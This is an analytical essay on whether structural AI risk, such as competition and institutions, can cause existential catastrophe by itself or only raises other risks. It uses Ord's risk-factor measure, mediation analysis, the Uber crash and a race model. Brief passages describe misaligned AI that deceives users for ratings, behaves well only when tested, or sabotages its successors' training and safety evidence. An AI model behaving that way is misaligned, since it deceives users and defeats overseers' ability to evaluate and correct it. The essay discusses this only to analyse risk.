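# Is structural AI risk a source of catastrophe or a risk factor?

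## Structural risk, risk factors and risk sources

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) arises from the conditions under which people build and use the technology, or from its effects on those conditions. Incentives, competition and institutions are the conditions that make up structure. A company responds to structure when it skips safety tests because a rival is about to release a similar product, and a government does so when it automates a military decision because it expects its adversary to do the same. A risk is structural when it would change little if only one of these actors behaved differently.

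People who study the gravest dangers from AI disagree about whether structural conditions can cause a catastrophe by themselves. Some hold that these conditions only make other dangers more likely. On this view, a race between companies is bad because it leads to faulty or stolen systems, which then do the damage. Others think structural conditions could cause a catastrophe even if nobody used AI maliciously and every system worked as its makers intended. Their main example of how this could happen is gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them.

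Catastrophe here means existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The wording goes back to Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) adopt this definition in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* and point out that it includes unrecoverable collapse, permanent stagnation and dystopia as well as extinction. Greaves warns in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that usage varies, and the choice of definition affects the dispute. If permanent disempowerment counts as a loss of potential, a world in which people live comfortably but can never again decide anything important is an existential catastrophe. The case that structural risk is a source of catastrophe is much harder to make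 if only extinction counts.

### Misuse, misalignment and accident

The debate compares structure with three more familiar causes, which may be called direct sources.

Misuse means using AI to do harm on purpose, for example by fabricating a realistic video of a politician to disrupt an election.

An accident is harm caused by an AI system that fails or behaves in an unintended way, but not because it is pursuing goals of its own. The standard example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and hits another vehicle.

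An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Suppose a company trains an assistant to earn good ratings from users, hoping to make it helpful, but the assistant ends up pursuing the ratings themselves and deceives users to get them. The assistant is competently pursuing the wrong goal rather than malfunctioning.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) described dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents as the prevailing approach at the time. Its accident category covers any harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, which is broad enough to include misalignment. Separating misalignment from other accidents is useful when assessing catastrophic risk, because an engineer can usually find and repair a fault that has no purpose behind it, whereas a capable system with its own goal may have reason to get around the repair.

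### The structural perspective

The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe accepted that misuse and accidents were real problems. But they argued that analysts who sort harms into these two categories tend to look only at the last step of a causal chain, meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Policy then focuses on that step too, by restricting access and punishing malicious users, or by seeking better engineering and more cautious engineers. Analysts overlook whatever made the malicious user or the hurried engineer likely in the first place, and so miss the chance to intervene earlier.

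They proposed to add a structural perspective, which consists of asking two questions.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked whether AI could shift political, social and economic structures so that even competent and well-meaning decision-makers come under pressure to make harmful or risky choices. Their main example is nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state deters attack because it could still strike back after being hit, for instance with missiles on submarines that an enemy cannot find. If AI could analyse enough surveillance data to track those submarines, the state could no longer be sure of striking back. A state that fears losing its weapons has a reason to use them early in a crisis, even if its aims are purely defensive. The resulting war might involve no AI system, but AI would have made it more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible the scenario is. They also listed milder effects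 of the same type, such as monopolies (if AI gives larger companies an advantage), displaced workers and the erosion of privacy.

The other question is how existing structures affect decisions about AI. Harm from those decisions may at first look like a plain accident, as it did when an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also cite Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, on weapons that act without human control. Work thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did and American forces were at a disadvantage against opponents operating at machine speed. An official in that position may field the weapons despite knowing they are unreliable. Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can change everyone's incentives at once. No comparable authority governs countries, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe expected structural problems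 between states to be harder to solve.

The structural perspective differs from the two older ones, misuse and accident, in how much it expects a change in one agent to reduce risk. An analyst who thinks in terms of misuse imagines a malicious person with different motives or less access, while one who thinks in terms of accidents imagines a more patient or more skilful engineer. Either change would have made harm considerably less likely. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations a change in one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same, as when one of five racing companies drops out and the other four continue.

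The criterion is useful, but it comes in degrees, since a single actor can matter a great deal when there are only two or three. It must also apply only to actors inside the situation. A legislature might change the risk a lot by passing a new liability law, but it would do so by altering the structure. Most importantly, a risk can meet the criterion however the harm occurs. Suppose that all five companies skip the same safety test because each fears falling behind. Reforming one of them barely changes the risk, so the risk is structural, but the resulting disaster is still an accident. A risk can therefore meet Zwetsloot and Dafoe's criterion without supporting the claim that structure causes catastrophes by itself.

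### A perspective or a category

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone argue that structural risk is primarily a perspective on risk. The term suggests a third category alongside misuse and accident, but they argue that this reading is mistaken, or at least was never the main idea. Taking a structural perspective means asking how incentives make actors, including competent and well-intentioned ones, more likely to do things that result in harm, and this question applies to any risk. For example, when researchers publish a powerful language model for prestige and propagandists then use it to spread falsehoods, the case involves misuse and also has a structural cause.

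So asking "what share of existential risk from AI is structural?" may make no sense, because shares require categories that do not overlap. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking instead how important structural causes are for a particular risk, and how much an effort to reshape incentives would reduce that risk compared with other measures. They allow that someone could still define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, as long as they state that definition and accept that its boundaries are vague. A later commenter on their post is more sceptical, writing that when things go wrong, the reason may be ill intent, incompetence or incentives, and is often a complicated mixture. The commenter thinks that labelling each case by what it "mostly" is adds little, because nobody has said what "mostly" means.

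Another contribution to the same discussion uses a scale from law, which runs from intent through oblique intent (harm as a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of harm) and negligence down to true accident. Much structural risk seems to belong in the middle of that scale. For example, a company may release a product that it knows will probably cause damage, because its competitors will release theirs regardless. The company expects the damage but does not intend it, so neither "misuse" nor "accident" describes its conduct well.

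Clarke and Whittlestone think that some scenarios involve neither malice nor incompetence. The nuclear example can be one of them. They also point to accounts of a slow transition to advanced AI in which capable, well-meaning people hand more and more control to AI systems because they cannot otherwise stay economically or militarily competitive. They write that such risks do not overlap with misuse or accident risks.

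That is an important concession to the idea of structure as a source, but it proves less than it may seem to, because Clarke and Whittlestone compared structure with only two alternatives, and misalignment is a third. They describe the stories in which AI systems are handed control as alignment failures, where competitive pressure plays a key part and the systems gradually gain control over the future. If the systems pursue goals that nobody intended, misalignment is involved, even if no person is to blame. For structure to be the source, the story must still be plausible without misalignment as well.

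### Risk factors

The term "risk factor" comes from public health. Ord, who worked on global health before he turned to existential risk, took the idea from research on the global burden of disease. Researchers in that field sort ill health by cause, with categories such as cancer and heart disease. They also estimate how much ill health there would be if nobody smoked. Smoking is not an illness, so it is not one of the categories, but it contributes to several of them.

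Ord applied the same two-way division to existential risk. One can sort the total into asteroids, engineered pandemics, unaligned AI and so on, or ask how much it would fall in a world without war between great powers. Ord calls anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe an existential risk factor, and anything that lowers it a security factor. *Existential risk factor*, an EA Forum encyclopedia entry that cites page 179 of *The Precipice*, gives the definition in almost the same words.

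"Raises" has a causal meaning here. In medicine, as Our World in Data explains, "risk factor" can also mean anything that predicts an outcome, whether or not it causes it. Heavy coffee drinking may be a risk factor for lung cancer in this weaker sense, while smoking is one in the stronger sense because it causes the cancer. Only the causal sense is useful in the debate about structure, because if intense competition and AI disasters only tended to occur in the same periods, reducing the competition would not protect anyone.

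The size of a risk factor is a difference between two probabilities:

contribution of a factor = P(catastrophe, as things stand) − P(catastrophe, with the factor removed)

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord estimates how much great-power war contributes to existential risk. He puts the total risk over the coming century at one in six, or about 16.7 per cent. If it were certain that no great powers would go to war, or come close to it, during that time, countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons, and Ord guesses that about a tenth of the total risk would disappear. The risk would fall from 16.7 to 15 per cent, so on his estimate great-power war contributes about 1.7 percentage points. He considers the risk from asteroids to be far below one per cent, so by this measure a person who works on relations between the United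 States and China may be addressing a larger share of existential risk than a person who tracks asteroids.

The figures are personal judgements. Ord says, in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, that his estimates should convey the right order of magnitude and nothing more precise. *A critique of The Precipice* doubts even that, citing a lack of known evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead and the lack of a track record of existential catastrophes to check estimates against. A risk factor's contribution also depends on current conditions. Ord has since written that Russia's invasion of Ukraine left the nuclear situation markedly worse than anyone anticipated when he was writing the book. By his measure, that should make great-power war a larger factor than it was in 2020.

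None of this damages the measure itself, which has two properties that matter for the argument about structure.

Contributions can overlap, so they need not add up to the total risk. Suppose there is a ten per cent chance of a catastrophe that requires both a reckless race between companies and a flaw in the system that wins it. Removing either the race or the flaw would eliminate the whole risk, so each contributes ten percentage points to a risk of ten. Our World in Data's *Why isn't it possible to sum up the deaths* makes the same point with liver cancer, which chronic drinking and some hepatitis viruses can both cause, so a single death may be preventable in more than one way. This also resolves Clarke and Whittlestone's worry. Although structure has no definite share of the total, one can still ask how far the total would fall if structure were different, which is close to the question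 they recommend.

A risk factor can do more harm by increasing other risks than it does directly, so calling something "only a risk factor" is no reason to neglect it. Ord estimates a roughly one in a thousand chance that climate change itself will destroy humanity's potential this century. He also suggests tentatively that the strain it puts on governments and international institutions could increase the biggest risks by a tenth. He puts the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten, so raising that risk alone by a tenth would add about one percentage point, or about ten times the direct risk from climate change. Ord stresses that he is only sketching how the numbers might combine, and his overall guess for climate change as a risk factor is lower, between 0.1 and 1 per cent.

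The measure is harder to apply to structure than to great-power war, because it is easy to imagine a century without such a war but hard to imagine a world without incentives or institutions. Anyone who wants to "remove" structure has to say what would replace it, such as binding safety standards or a treaty that slows all the competitors together, and the result will depend on the replacement. Ord's more practical worry is that almost everything in society bears on existential risk to some extent, so people who already care about education or world peace could use the concept to justify whatever they were going to do anyway.

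### Why a source is also a risk factor

Some statements of Ord's idea of a risk factor make it seem that structure must be either a source of catastrophe or a risk factor. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a risk factor as something that "may not directly constitute an existential risk" but can make a catastrophe more probable or weaken humanity's ability to respond to one. *A critique of The Precipice* goes further and treats risk factors as things that raise the chance of catastrophe without being direct existential threats, so under its definition nothing could be both a source and a risk factor.

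By Ord's definition, every source of catastrophe is also a risk factor. He says that one can ask of anything what would happen without it. Without misuse, misalignment or asteroids, the probability of catastrophe would be lower, so each is a risk factor. Ord's treatment of climate change fits this reading, since he gives one estimate for it as an existential risk and another as a risk factor. Great-power war, the textbook example of something that is only a risk factor, may also be a source. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century at between 0.05 and 2 per cent.

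People on both sides can therefore accept that structure is a risk factor for AI catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen defend a version of this claim, proposing that the effects of present-day AI on power relations and information magnify dangers that researchers had already identified. The two sides disagree about whether structure is also a source of catastrophe.

A pathway is any sequence of causes that ends in catastrophe. The mediated effect of structure is the part of its effect on the probability of catastrophe that passes through misuse, misalignment or accident, as when a race leads a company to release a system with a dangerous flaw. The direct effect is the part that passes through none of the three. Nuclear war after the loss of a secure second strike would technically count as a direct effect, but it is a weak argument for calling structure a source, because nuclear weapons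 are already an established source. A stronger argument would need a pathway that involves no established source of catastrophe. Those who regard structure as only a risk factor think no such pathway exists, or that none is likely enough to matter, while those who regard it as a source think there is at least one.

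## How to test whether structure is a source

Risk managers have a standard definition of "source", but it is too broad to settle the dispute. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a risk source as an "element which alone or in combination has the potential to give rise to risk", and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) uses the same wording. The words "in combination" make the definition cover almost anything. A race between companies that does harm only when one of them releases a faulty system would qualify, because the race and the fault together give rise to risk. An older version, still found in the IADC Lexicon's *Risk source*, includes the phrase "intrinsic potential" but adds that a source can be intangible, so incentives could qualify under it too. ISO also has a separate term, "risk driver", for a factor with a major influence on risk,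 but structure could meet both definitions.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, applies the ISO definition to AI, and structure easily meets it. One of the six risks Chin models is a war that grows out of international competition over AI, in which the hazard is the destabilised geopolitical environment itself. Chin concedes that the line between hazards and other risk sources is partly subjective.

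People who regard structure as only a risk factor could accept all of this. Testing whether structure can cause a catastrophe without a direct source requires a narrower definition than ISO's.

### Three candidate tests

Structure counts as a source under the last-step test if it is the final step before the harm. It counts under the pathway test if it can produce a catastrophe with no direct source involved, and under the blocking test if a catastrophe would still be possible even if people blocked every direct source.

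These tests can give different answers. Suppose several countries compete to automate their economies and governments. Every AI system does what its users want, but waiting for human approval slows decisions, so countries that insist on it fall behind. After forty years, the last parliament that can still overrule AI systems votes to give up that power for good. The final step is a vote by particular people, so structure fails the last-step test. It passes the pathway test because the story contains no misuse, misalignment or accident, and it passes the blocking test because there was no direct source to block.

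In a version of this case with one change, a country in a hurry puts a faulty system in charge of critical infrastructure in the twentieth year, and the system's failure destroys civilisation. The final step is an accident and the pathway contains an accident, so structure fails both the last-step test and the pathway test. But it still passes the blocking test, because if engineers had found the fault in time, the competition would have gone on and the parliament would have voted twenty years later.

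The last-step test is the easiest to apply, but it uses the wrong criterion. Incentives and institutions affect the world only through what people and machines do, so some act or event will nearly always come between structure and the harm. The test would even rule out causes that everyone accepts. If a terrorist uses AI to design a virus, the final step before each death is an infection, yet nobody would deny that misuse was the source. Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised this habit of looking only at the last step.

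The pathway test and the blocking test are both worth keeping. The pathway test is about how catastrophes would happen in the world as it is, and the blocking test is about what risk would remain if safety work succeeded completely.

### Splitting the probability

To make the pathway test precise, choose a period, such as the coming century, and specify the structural conditions, such as binding international safety rules or an unrestrained race. Any AI catastrophe in that period either has a direct source on its pathway or does not. The probability of catastrophe therefore splits into two parts:

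P(catastrophe | conditions) = P(catastrophe with a direct source | conditions) + P(catastrophe without a direct source | conditions)

The vertical bar means "given". We can call the last term the structural part. Structure is a source if the structural part rises as conditions get worse.

A direct source counts as part of a pathway only if it helped cause the catastrophe. Somebody will certainly use an AI system to commit fraud during a decades-long decline, and if every such crime counted, the structural part would be zero by definition. The structural part also excludes nuclear war because it is already an established source.

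In these terms, the mediated effect of structure is how much the part with a direct source changes when conditions go from good to bad, and the direct effect is how much the structural part changes. Both ideas come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how much of a cause's influence passes through an intermediate variable.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001), a standard text in that field, illustrates the distinction with a contraceptive pill that may cause thrombosis (blood clots). The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself makes thrombosis more likely. So the pill could raise the risk directly and lower it indirectly, and a study that measured only the total effect might miss the danger. Another example is lawsuits over sex discrimination in hiring. An applicant's sex may have affected her education and so her qualifications, but the court wants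 to know whether the employer would have treated a man with the same qualifications differently. Similarly, the dispute about structure is over whether it can lead to catastrophe directly or only through dangerous systems.

### An example with invented numbers

The figures below are invented to show how the split works. Good conditions might be a world with enforceable safety standards, and bad conditions a world without them. Cases A and B are two views of what would happen under bad conditions.

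| Conditions | With a direct source | Structural part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Bad, case A | 9% | 0% | 9% |
| Bad, case B | 9% | 2% | 11% |

Ord's measure is the difference between total risk in bad conditions and in good ones. It is 6 percentage points in case A and 8 in case B, so structure is a serious risk factor in both. But the measure cannot show whether structure is a source, because it would also be 8 if bad conditions led to an 11 per cent risk of accidents and no other risk.

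Separating the mediated effect from the direct effect distinguishes the two cases. The mediated effect is 6 points in both. In case A the direct effect is zero, so structure is only a risk factor. In case B the direct effect is 2 points, so structure is also a source. Someone who believes case A should spend everything on preventing misuse, misalignment and accidents, whether directly or by changing structure. Someone who believes case B has a further reason to change structure, because some of the risk would remain even with perfect safeguards against those three.

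A treatment can change what people die of without changing the total number of deaths. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, reanalyse data from a trial in which 125 men with prostate cancer received a high dose of oestrogen and 127 received a placebo. In the oestrogen group, 26 men died of prostate cancer and 63 of other causes. In the placebo group, 35 died of prostate cancer and 54 of other causes. Both groups had 89 deaths, so anyone who counted only deaths would conclude that the treatment had almost no effect. The causes of death suggest that it may have prevented some cancer deaths and caused some deaths of other kinds. The groups are small and these are raw counts, so chance could explain part of the difference, but the totals alone would give no reason to suspect either effect.

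Young and colleagues also confirm that when either of two events rules out the other, a treatment's effect on the chance that one of them happens is the sum of its effects on the chance of each. The split into 6 and 2 therefore adds up to 8.

### Blocking the direct sources

Imagine a hundred possible versions of the century under the bad conditions of case B. Nine end in a catastrophe with a direct source, two end in a structural catastrophe, and 89 avoid both. Now suppose that safety work blocks every direct source. This prevents nine catastrophes, but the race continues in those nine versions, and some may still end in a structural catastrophe. If a third of them do, the structural part becomes 2% + 3% = 5%.

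Blocking the direct sources lowers the total risk by 6 percentage points, from 11 per cent to 5, although catastrophes involving those sources accounted for 9 points of the original risk.

Epidemiologists know this as the problem of competing causes of death. A man who dies of heart disease cannot later die of prostate cancer, so heart disease prevents some cancer deaths. Curing one disease then helps less than its death toll suggests, because the people it would have killed eventually die of something else. *Disease Prevention*, a study of how eliminating particular diseases would affect life expectancy and health costs, calculates that eliminating all cancers and other tumours would raise men's life expectancy at birth only from 78.5 to 82.6 years. In the same way, a civilisation destroyed by an accident cannot later lose control of its economy and government, however far that process had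 already gone.

The share of saved worlds that later fail matters a great deal and is easy to underestimate. Demographers often use a cause-deleted life table, which sets the death rate from one cause to zero and leaves all other death rates unchanged, as *The adult mortality profile by cause of death* explains. In case B, two of the 91 worlds that avoid a catastrophe with a direct source fail structurally, a rate of about 2.2 per cent. Under the life-table assumption, the nine saved worlds would fail at the same rate. They would add only about 0.2 points, and the structural part would be 2.2 per cent instead of 5.

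But the saved worlds are unlikely to be typical. In them, a hurried company released a dangerous system or a government armed itself recklessly, so competition was probably fiercer than average, and preventing the disaster leaves that competition in place. Young and colleagues show that if some unmeasured condition makes both causes of death more likely, statisticians cannot tell from the data what would happen if one cause disappeared. Intense competition could be such a condition here. The cause-deleted figure is therefore probably too low, though a third may still be too high.

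The blocking test can also change the verdict in case A. If a third of the nine saved worlds later fail, the structural part rises from zero to 3 per cent. The pathway test detects no structural catastrophes in case A because accidents and misuse always happen first, whereas the blocking test detects those that would happen if accidents and misuse were prevented.

Worse conditions could even reduce the structural part. Young and colleagues give the extreme example of a treatment that immediately kills every patient by causing heart disease. Nobody who receives it dies of prostate cancer, so by one measure it protects against prostate cancer perfectly. Similarly, if a race became so reckless that a faulty system always destroyed civilisation within five years, there would be no time for a slow loss of human control. The structural part would be zero, but that would not show that the race was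 structurally safe. Young and colleagues recommend reporting the effect on both causes of death, so that readers can see when fewer people die of one cause because more die of the other.

This complication would disappear if structure did not affect the direct sources. According to *Illustrating implications of misaligned causal questions and statistics* (2025), the total effect of a treatment on one cause of death isolates the mechanism of interest if there is good reason to think the treatment does not affect the competing causes. There is no such reason in the case of structure, since both sides of the dispute believe that a race makes accidents and misuse more likely.

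Mediation analysis offers two ways to deal with the problem, both of which hold the intermediate cause fixed. Pearl explains them with a drug that gives some patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. The controlled direct effect is what the drug would do if every patient took the same fixed dose of aspirin. The natural direct effect is what it would do if each patient took as much aspirin as he would have taken without the drug. The two effects can differ. If a patient takes aspirin only when he is on the drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin, the natural direct effect is zero, but the controlled direct effect at a normal dose of aspirin is not.

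For structure, the controlled direct effect corresponds to the blocking test, with direct sources fixed at zero. It is the structural part under bad conditions minus the structural part under good conditions, with direct sources blocked in both. In case B, the first figure is 5 per cent. If we assume that the three worlds saved in good conditions stay safe, since they have working safety standards, the second figure is zero and the controlled direct effect is 5 percentage points.

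The natural direct effect is the change in risk when conditions are made bad but direct sources stay at the level they would have had in good conditions. Direct sources then destroy three worlds out of a hundred instead of nine. Two of the six worlds spared fail structurally, and the two original structural catastrophes still happen. The total risk is 7 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in good conditions, so the natural direct effect is 4 percentage points.

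The direct effect of structure in case B is therefore 2 points if the direct sources operate as usual, 4 if they stay at their good-conditions level and 5 if they are absent, so structure is a source on all three measures. In case A the figures are 0, 2 and 3, so whether structure is a source depends on the measure.

The choice should depend on the purpose. A forecaster who wants to know how the century is likely to go needs the simple split. A government deciding whether safeguards against accidents, misuse and misalignment would be enough needs the blocking test. Naimi (2014) similarly suggests that controlled direct effects may serve public health questions better than natural ones. For the dispute about structure, a positive result on the pathway test is more convincing because it does not rely on an imaginary world without direct sources. A negative result on that test is weaker evidence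 because it may only mean that other catastrophes would come first.

### Limits of the tests

We have no data that would determine any of these numbers. The oestrogen trial had a placebo group, but AI has only one history, and nobody can randomly assign some civilisations to a race and others to a treaty. Pearl notes that even experiments that randomise both the treatment and the intermediate cause do not, in general, let researchers estimate natural effects. After two statisticians pointed this out in 1992, research on natural effects stopped for nine years because people thought the concept had no empirical content. Work on AI is at a much earlier stage. Chin draws step-by-step pathways from hazards to harms but assigns no probabilities to them.

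It is also unclear what blocking every direct source would involve. Researchers who study competing causes of death have the same problem. *Understanding the Impact of Competing Events on Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation* (2023) notes that it is hard to imagine an intervention that removes all risk of heart disease from a cancer trial. Young and colleagues discuss a study of infections that patients catch in hospital, where going home is a competing event because it ends the patient's exposure. A hospital could delay some discharges, but keeping every recovered patient there would be unrealistic.

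Another difficulty with AI is that blocking the direct sources might also change structure. Stopping all misuse could require monitoring everyone who has a powerful computer. This would give the monitoring agency a new and dangerous concentration of power, which might raise the structural risk. Preventing all accidents could require years of testing before each release, which would slow the race and might lower the structural risk. Anyone who uses the blocking test should therefore say how the direct sources are blocked.

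The tests also give a yes-or-no answer, but the question is partly about size. If bad conditions raised the structural part from zero to one in a million, structure would formally be a source, but few people would change their priorities. So the view that structure is only a risk factor still holds if the structural part is tiny compared with the mediated effect, both now and after safety work has reduced the direct sources.

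Finally, the split depends on where one draws the boundaries of the direct sources, and the boundary of "accident" is hard to draw. Chin describes the flash crash of May 2010, when American shares lost almost a trillion dollars in value and recovered within half an hour. Investigators traced the fall to a single large sell order and the automated selling that followed. If each trading program did what its owner had built it to do, no single system failed, and the crash came from how the programs interacted. An analyst who counts harmful interactions between working systems as accidents will find fewer structural catastrophes than one who counts only failures of particular systems.

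The definition of misalignment matters even more, because people use the word in several senses. Suppose the 2 per cent in case B consists of worlds where every AI system follows its users' instructions, but the combined result is a society that no longer responds to what people want. These are structural catastrophes under the narrow definition used so far, which considers only a system's own goals. A broader definition might call AI misaligned whenever its overall effect on society conflicts with human interests. The 2 per cent would then count under direct sources, raising their total to 11 per cent and reducing the structural part to zero. Structure would no longer count as a source, even though the total risk and the events in those worlds would be the same.

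## Competitive pressure and the causes it strengthens

Competition between AI developers can make accidents, misalignment and misuse more likely, in different ways. In the case of accidents, suppose a developer has finished training a model and could spend another three months testing it. If it waits, it may lose customers, investors and staff to a competitor, while most of the benefit would go to other people whom a faulty system might hurt. So the developer tests for one month and releases the model with a fault that a second month would have revealed. When a power company later relies on the model, the fault causes an accident.

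Less testing also makes misalignment harder to catch. A system with an unintended goal may behave well whenever it can tell that someone is testing it. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's policy for managing catastrophic risks, describes a technology that "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". If a system can do this, researchers need slower methods, such as studying its internal workings, and a race leaves them less time to develop them.

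Competition makes misuse more likely by pushing companies to release models earlier and more widely. Some models could help a person with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's protections for such models include automatic filters, access controls and payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters. These all take work, and a company in a hurry may release a model before its protections are good enough. It may also neglect the security of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the filters.

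A race also gives companies a reason to let AI systems act with more autonomy before anyone understands them well. AI companies already use their models to build the next ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the gain to AI. A company that kept its models away from this work until it understood them would give up that speed. But a misaligned system doing this work could cause lasting damage. Anthropic warns in its policy that such a system might interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

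In each of these cases, competition led to harm only through another cause. It would have done no harm if the model had been free of faults, if nobody had wanted to make a weapon, or if the autonomous system had shared its developers' goals.

### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that the car detected Herzberg early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators at first blamed the car's computer vision. They write that engineers had turned the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit because of its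 poor market prospects.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, confirmed part of this account. Its preliminary report, which Fortune (2018) covered, stated that the sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact and that the automatic braking on Uber's car was disabled. Its final report described two separate decisions by Uber. The company had deactivated Volvo's built-in emergency braking without fully replacing it. It had also designed its own system not to brake in an emergency if a crash was already unavoidable, even though braking might have softened the impact. The NTSB concluded that both decisions made the tests riskier.

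However, Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never predicted her path correctly, classifying her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. It did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the braking its design allowed could no longer prevent one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's claim that the emergency brake would have prevented the crash is therefore too simple, at least for Uber's own system.

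The NTSB named the human operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been watching the road. The agency also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked what the remaining operator was doing. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

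The NTSB's findings include nothing about rival companies or the chief executive's plans. This does not refute Zwetsloot and Dafoe, since market pressure could have produced the poor safety culture. But the investigation is much stronger evidence for their claim that Uber took shortcuts than for their explanation of why it did.

The crash also fits awkwardly with their criterion that a risk is structural if it would change little when one actor behaved differently. An attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg's life. But the NTSB considered long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works, so another operator might have done the same. Whichever explanation of Uber's conduct is right, the death required the system to misjudge its surroundings, so any competitive pressure acted through an accident.

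### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the same idea mathematically. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

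The number *μ* determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is large, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting back on safety. When *μ* is small, a reckless team can overtake a much more skilful one.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

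Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. They start with teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. Suppose all teams have the same safety level *s*, and one considers lowering its own by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, because the AI succeeds with probability *s* and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now faces an extra risk *ε* of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

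*ε* × *s* × *e* / *μ* = *ε* / *n*, which gives *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If the result is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60 per cent. With only two teams, both choose complete safety, and the probability is zero.

The outcome changes when every team knows the others' capabilities. The most capable team still wins, but its safety level, *s*, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, so it could expect at most *s* − Δ from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between teams. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as *s* is no greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, the highest that gives the second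 team no reason to overtake. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses 0.4. If its lead shrinks to 0.1, it chooses 0.2.

In an intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take greater risks. The formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when *μ* = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
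|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Surprisingly, disaster is least likely when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because knowing that they are weak, or that a rival is close behind, gives them a reason to take risks.

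Extra teams can instead lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With *μ* = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against four others. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend mergers in most situations. They also suggest building trust between teams and steering research towards methods in which recklessness brings little advantage.

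Competition does harm in this model only by lowering the winner's safety level. If that level is 1, the probability of disaster is zero, however many teams there are and however hostile they are to one another. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues list an "AI race" as a separate category of catastrophic risk, but in this model a race is purely a risk factor, with no direct effect. Armstrong and colleagues built that into the model, so their results are not evidence that real competition has no direct effect. The model does predict a mediated effect, in that a company will take more precautions when it has a larger lead.

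### What AI companies did in 2026

Anthropic's old policy, as Williams and Freund summarise it in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed the company to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with narrower commitments. Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

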